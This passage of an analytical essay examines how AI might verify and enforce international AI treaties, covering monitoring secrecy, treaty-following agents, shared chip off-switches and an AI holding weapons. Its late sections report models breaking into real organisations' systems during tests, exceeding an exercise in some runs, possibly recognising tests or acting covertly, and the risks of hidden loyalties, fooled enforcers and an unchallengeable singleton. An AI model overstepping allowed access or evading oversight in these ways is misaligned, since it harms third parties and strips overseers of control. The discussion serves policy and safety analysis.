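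Daley thinks these fears would reinforce one another. A government worried about spying supplies less data, which leaves the other country less sure that it is complying. Treaty opponents in that other country use the doubt to demand stricter proof, as American opponents of a nuclear test ban did. Stricter proof requires more access, which makes the first government more worried about spying. Better monitors can therefore make agreement harder, even though they detect more cheating.

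The optimists and Daley are partly talking about different programs. The optimists' program runs inside a sealed data centre, where both governments can limit what it reports. Daley fears a program run by an intelligence agency, which can use it on anything the treaty makes available and on whatever its own spies and satellites collect. No treaty is likely to prevent that. A sealed data centre would still help, because a daily yes or no for each site reveals much less to a foreign analyst than a log of chip use.

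The register of chips is a harder problem because it has to show the other side where the chips are and how many each site has, however well the scheme conceals what the data centres are doing. This may not matter much for the largest sites, which foreign intelligence agencies probably know about already. But a rule that covers every group of more than 16 H100s would also reveal small sites that armies and intelligence agencies had kept secret.

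The MIRI draft uses this exposure to help enforce the treaty. Scher and colleagues want to gather chips into fewer places partly so that other countries can watch them more easily, and disable them if a government breaks the treaty. This makes the threat of punishment more believable, but it also gives honest governments a reason to stay out, because joining would mean giving their rivals a list of targets. The Soviet Union had the same fear about admitting atomic inspectors.

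Daley thinks the problem may be solvable. He wants designers to separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and to let the inspected government audit what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He reports that researchers have reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but that nobody has shown this would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state. He also recommends joint tests before governments settle their positions. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but their work took two decades, which he thinks is far too long for AI.

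### Which reasons for refusal would weaken

The easiest objection to meet would probably be the risk to commercial secrets, which worried West Germany and Japan in the talks on nuclear safeguards. A company that could prove it had obeyed a limit without showing anyone its code would have much less to fear. The MIRI draft instead requires developers to show inspectors all their training code, but a treaty that regulated only the largest training runs might not need this.

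AI might also let governments admit fewer foreign inspectors. This would have mattered to Stalin, and it could matter to China's leaders now. But machines can replace inspectors mainly at declared sites. People would still have to search for hidden chips, and Scher and colleagues also propose that governments interview the researchers able to build advanced AI, who they think may number in the tens of thousands.

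Better privacy does much less to reassure a government that wants to hide weakness, as Britain's did in 1932. A country with fewer working chips than its rivals believe would have the same reason to avoid an accurate count, and even a perfectly secure monitor would have to report the number.

A government that expects to win the race has little reason to accept limits. Daley assumes that both sides expect AI development to continue and that neither thinks a small lead would become permanent. A side that does think a small lead would become permanent will not want to give its rival warning. The trailing country faces the commitment problem Fearon described, because a hidden breakthrough could make its rival's promises of restraint worthless. Verification helps here only if it detects the breakthrough while the trailing country can still respond.

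A government that intends to cheat has a reason to refuse better monitoring. A refusal would therefore be useful to know about, but it would not prove bad intentions, since an honest government might also stay out to protect its military secrets.

### After a breach

If monitors worked perfectly and reported that a country had trained an illegal model, other governments could no longer excuse inaction by calling the evidence doubtful. But doubt about the evidence was not the main obstacle in the worst nuclear cases. North Korea, for example, faced no UN sanctions until thirteen years after the IAEA's first finding against it. A government could also break the treaty openly, and Scher and colleagues accept that their methods for detecting secret violations would not stop it.

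The problem is worse for AI because a country might finish training a model in weeks. Daley points out that if monitors raise the alarm after someone has copied the model, they provide information too late for it to serve as a warning. He recommends monitoring during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in steps, from closer inspection to loss of access to the other side's markets. Governments would agree on these measures in advance, but unless the hardware could stop a training run, they would still have to decide to carry them out.

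Late penalties could still do some good. A stolen or illegal model needs chips to run, and a great many of them to do the work of thousands of people. Other countries could stop selling chips to the violator or, if it were weak enough, force it to shut down its data centres. Because hidden copies of the model might remain, they could not be sure of undoing the breach, as they can be when they remove enriched uranium.

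The United States and China would be much harder to punish. Under the MIRI draft, a report that one of them had broken the limit would go to a Council on which the accused country had a veto. The other could impose sanctions, or attack data centres in a country with nuclear weapons. It could also start its own forbidden training run, which would probably be its quickest and least dangerous response but would end the treaty.

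## Whether AI could act as a trusted enforcer

Even with perfect monitoring, governments would still decide whether to punish a breach, and one of those governments might be the violator. Some writers on AI therefore want machines to do part of the enforcement too. The most modest design would make each country's own AI systems refuse orders that break a treaty. A stronger one would let countries switch off one another's data centres, and the most ambitious would give an AI control of weapons.

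### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

An AI agent is a program that can carry out a long task by itself, such as planning supplies for an army or breaking into a computer network. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states build agents that obey their owners except where an order would breach a designated treaty. Suppose two states have promised not to attack each other's power grids, and an official in one of them tells an agent to get into the other's grid. The agent would first work through the order roughly like this:

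1. It looks for anything in the goal, or in its own plan, that the treaty might forbid.
2. It finds the relevant article and considers what the words could mean.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other rules of international law or the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty.
4. It estimates how likely the act is to be a breach, and compares this with the legal risk the parties have agreed to accept.
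5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and may suggest a lawful alternative.

This treaty-following AI would prevent some breaches instead of punishing them, so it needs no vote and gives no foreign body power over the state. It could also prevent breaches that no one ordered. An AI agent loyal to its government but with no regard for law might break a treaty because it judged that this would help, and the victim could not tell whether anyone had ordered it. Human officials sometimes refuse orders to break a treaty, or leak them to the press. The paper cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

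Each agent would at first interpret the treaty for itself, as governments do now. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to start from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and to consider how the parties have since applied the treaty. AI systems already do some of this work well. In an experiment at the 2025 Jessup competition, an international law contest for students, AI-written arguments received average to superior marks, although judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation.

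Government lawyers usually look for a defensible reading that suits their client, and governments would probably want their AI agents to do the same. Two countries' agents could then each read the same treaty article in their own country's favour. A state could also plant false evidence of how others had applied the treaty. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, was publishing up to 10,000 articles a day by 2025, probably to influence AI systems. Tests found that leading chatbots repeated false stories at least 33 per cent of the time.

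The treaty could create a tribunal of human judges to settle disagreements, and every agent would follow its rulings. A state that loses at the International Court of Justice still has to decide whether to obey, but this tribunal's rulings would change the agents' behaviour without waiting for a state to decide. Because of this power, a government that disliked the rulings might block the appointment of new judges, as the United States did at the World Trade Organization.

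The simplest way around the treaty would be to use agents that were not built to follow it. A state could run them in a hidden data centre, or let a private company do so and deny involvement. It could also have people do the work instead. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that governments could accept responsibility for every agent on their territory, and that monitors could check whether anyone had altered the approved models. These measures would bring back the problems of inspection. The design would help a government keep its word and prove it, but would do much less to stop one that had decided to cheat.

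### Switches in other countries' hands

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that great powers would probably threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that seemed likely to give its owner dominance. Shared off-switches would turn this threat into an agreed procedure. In one version, states would move most of their advanced chips to a few remote sites under an international organisation. Its executive would resemble the High Authority, which from 1952 oversaw the coal and steel industries of six West European countries.

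The organisation could deny a violator the best AI models, then all advanced models, and finally ordinary compute. Each heavier penalty would require a larger majority. If about 30 per cent of members agreed, they could also shut down chips remotely without going through the organisation, in case someone had captured it, although governments might choose a higher threshold. As a last resort, any state with the means could bomb the sites, which would be far from cities to limit deaths.

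With 20 members, a 30 per cent rule would let any six of them shut down a violator's chips. The violator would need the other 14 members on its side to prevent this, so the support of one great power would not be enough. Snapback also kept any single country from blocking penalties on Iran, but governments still had to apply the sanctions, and Russia and China declined. A working off-switch would not rely on national officials to carry out the penalty. This would come closer to independent enforcement power than the Baruch Plan did, since Baruch never said who would impose his penalties.

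Six governments could also stop legitimate work, or threaten to, to win an unrelated dispute. If a country's hospitals and banks depended on the same chips, shutting the chips down would be more like a blockade than a fine. Requiring more governments to agree would make such abuse harder, but it would also make it easier for a real violator to find enough allies to block a shutdown.

The switch also has to keep working after a government decides to break the rules. A government with chips on its own soil could try to remove the controls, and hardware that could resist this is probably still years away. If the controls were removed, the other members would have to consider bombing. Against a nuclear power, they would have to choose between risking war and letting the violation stand, the same choice that made Walter Lippmann think the argument over Baruch's veto was pointless.

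Automatic enforcement would remove the vote, with the chips shutting down whenever monitors detected a breach. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a 2020 post by a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, explains that a simple device can make a threat believable because outsiders can see how it works. But simple devices cannot follow complicated agreements, and they can go off by mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm, which nobody could have done if the response had been automatic.

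### An AI in control of weapons

The argument for an armed AI starts from Fearon's and Powell's work on why rational states fight:

1. War and arms races persist because rivals cannot trust each other to keep a settlement or to be honest about their strength.
2. Within a country, the state solves this problem by punishing people who break contracts. Rival powers have never trusted a common body with enough force to do the same for them.
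3. States could bind an AI to fixed rules indefinitely, and all of them could inspect it. It could also examine their secrets without passing them on.
4. Rivals would therefore prefer to hand their weapons to such an AI, on terms that reflected their strength, instead of continuing to compete.

Supporters think this could happen through small agreements that lead to larger ones, perhaps quickly, rather than through a single treaty. AI systems might negotiate the details if leaders trusted them.

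The weakest step is the claim that states could bind an AI to fixed rules and check that it would keep to them. Developers can copy every number in a model, but they cannot tell from those numbers how it will behave in a new situation. Supporters accept this. They also accept that if two countries trained an enforcer together, one might secretly sabotage the training, and that any tool for detecting sabotage would itself need checking. They reply that states need only enough verification to make a deal worthwhile, and that very advanced AI might find better ways to verify compliance.

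The 2020 post was more doubtful, suggesting that AI systems trained by current methods might be as hard for one another to read as human brains are. It added that people, having evolved to cooperate, could even be more honest and credible than separately trained AI systems. The post considered a jointly built arbitrator with far more compute than the systems it judged, but left open how much more it would need. Researchers have billions of neurons, yet they still cannot fully explain the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302. The arbitrator would also be expensive, so the parties would have to gain more from their agreements than they paid to run it.

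A state allowed to inspect a complete copy of the enforcer might search for inputs that fooled it and rehearse an attack until it worked. If the builders kept parts of the enforcer secret to prevent this, other states would have to trust the builders. This is the transparency–security trade-off again, except that here inspection exposes the enforcer's weaknesses.

### Trust in AI systems in late 2026

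Developers cannot yet convince even friendly reviewers that a powerful AI will reliably follow rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment (a tendency to act against the developer's intentions) across all situations. The report acknowledged that the models might be better at acting covertly, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believed.

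Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument in October for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the models' misalignment did pose a low risk of catastrophe, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An AI able to restrain a great power would not have the limited abilities that were their main reason for thinking the risk was low.

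They also worked under restrictions that a rival government would be unlikely to accept. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much greater access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. If rival countries built an enforcer together, less of it might be hidden from them, but sharing the work would still teach the less advanced country how to make a very powerful AI.

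Recent accidents bear directly on whether an AI should control weapons. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of the incidents. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

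The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The models in both sets of tests were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show how often released models behave this way. But an armed enforcer would also have to tell a drill from a real attack, and its mistakes could kill people.

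In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the same institute in December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported that "alignment is not solved" and that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Tests may not make up for this, since models might recognise them, as Anthropic warned in August. If an AI enforcer could recognise a test, its good behaviour during the test would give governments less evidence of what it would do in a crisis.

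All this evidence concerns general-purpose models, which nobody designed to enforce a treaty, and methods may improve quickly. The evidence is therefore stronger against giving an AI weapons soon than against the idea in principle.

### Would the old objections still apply?

An AI could address one objection to an international army, that its soldiers might stay loyal to their home countries, better than any earlier plan did. Even the UN contingents proposed in 1947 would have been able to communicate directly with their governments, while an AI has no family or citizenship to protect. But the Soviet Union was more afraid that other powers would dominate the force, and one government or company could similarly control an AI by training a hidden loyalty into it. Building the AI jointly would help the countries able to check the work, but most others would have to rely on assurances from the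 United States or China.

A common force also had to be strong enough to defeat a great power, and Schelling thought that few people would believe its threats to bomb cities. Threats from a machine that followed fixed rules might be more believable, which would make it a better deterrent but also more dangerous if its rules were wrong or its information was false. Treaty-following agents do not have to defeat anyone, so they avoid this difficulty, but for the same reason they cannot stop a great power that uses other means.

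The atomic talks failed partly because each side wanted the other to give something up first. States could install treaty-following software at the same time, and neither would lose much if the other backed out. Handing over weapons simultaneously would be harder, because the two sides would have different numbers of them and might hide some. A country could also use the transition to build a better AI than the enforcer.

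Unequal power at the time of signing is harder to deal with, as a made-up example shows. Two states are dividing something worth 1, and a war would do 0.1 of damage to each. The leading state would have a 0.6 chance of winning a war today and, because its AI is improving quickly, a 0.9 chance next year.

- War today would leave the leader with 0.5 and its rival with 0.3.
- War next year would leave the leader with 0.8 and its rival with nothing, so a peaceful deal made then would give the rival at most 0.2.
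- The rival would therefore rather fight now than wait.
- If an enforcer could make a deal permanent today, any share for the leader between 0.5 and 0.7 would be better for both than fighting now.

This is a strong case for having an enforcer, because without one the leader could sign today's deal and demand more next year. But the leader will agree only if it believes its rival would fight. If it thinks the rival is bluffing, it expects at least 0.8 from waiting and has no reason to sign for 0.7. Critics fear that in a fast AI race, uncertainty about whether the rival would fight would lead to an attack instead of a settlement. Supporters accept that rapid change makes promises harder to trust, but think it also puts more pressure on leaders to negotiate while they can.

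Governments have also wanted the right to withdraw, as they did in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the treaty-following design could include a similar clause. An armed enforcer could hardly allow withdrawal, because a state that took its weapons back would threaten all the others. An expiry date would not solve this, since each side would start preparing for the enforcer's shutdown, and the commitment problem would return well before then.

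Supporters reply to all these objections that leaders need not trust an AI completely, because it only has to be less risky than the alternative, which might be war or falling hopelessly behind within months. By then armies and economies may already depend on AI, so leaders could be taking advice from systems they already trust with much else. Supporters are right to compare the risks, but the comparison should include milder options. Rivals could keep their own weapons and sign a narrower treaty, or continue to rely on deterrence, which has so far prevented nuclear war between great powers. The AI's advice could also be unreliable, particularly if both governments were consulting models with the same flaws.

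### Terms that nobody could change

States can leave international bodies, cut their funding or let them collapse, as they did with the League. This has often protected violators, but it has also limited the damage that a bad rule could do. An AI that held the world's weapons would not grow old, and no rival could force it out. A commenter on the 2020 post asked whether even an arbitrator that only verified promises would be a singleton, a single authority that nobody can challenge.

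Some supporters of an armed AI share this worry. The settlement would serve whoever held power at the time, which might not be the public. If AI systems were loyal to particular leaders rather than their countries, the leaders of the great powers could divide the world among themselves and make the arrangement permanent. Other supporters see more benefit in permanence, because it would end the competition that pushes states to neglect everything except power. They add that the parties could limit the enforcer to controlling weapons and leave culture and politics open. But rulers protected from both invasion and revolt would have little reason to leave politics open.

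*Treaty-Following AI* describes a smaller version of the danger, in which agents remain bound to a text written at one time. The tribunal it proposes could change the interpretation as circumstances changed, but it might also move so far from what the parties intended that states left the treaty. An armed enforcer would also need a procedure for changing how it interpreted its rules, because otherwise nobody could correct a mistake. But whoever controlled that procedure could rewrite the rules for everyone.

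A permanent settlement made in 1946 would have included several mistakes. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants overestimated how hard it would be to make bombs from denatured plutonium, and an enforcer bound to their text would have kept letting governments run power reactors on it. European governments, which still ruled most of Africa and much of Asia, would have helped write the terms, and an AI enforcing them might have treated the independence movements of the next thirty years as breaches of the peace.
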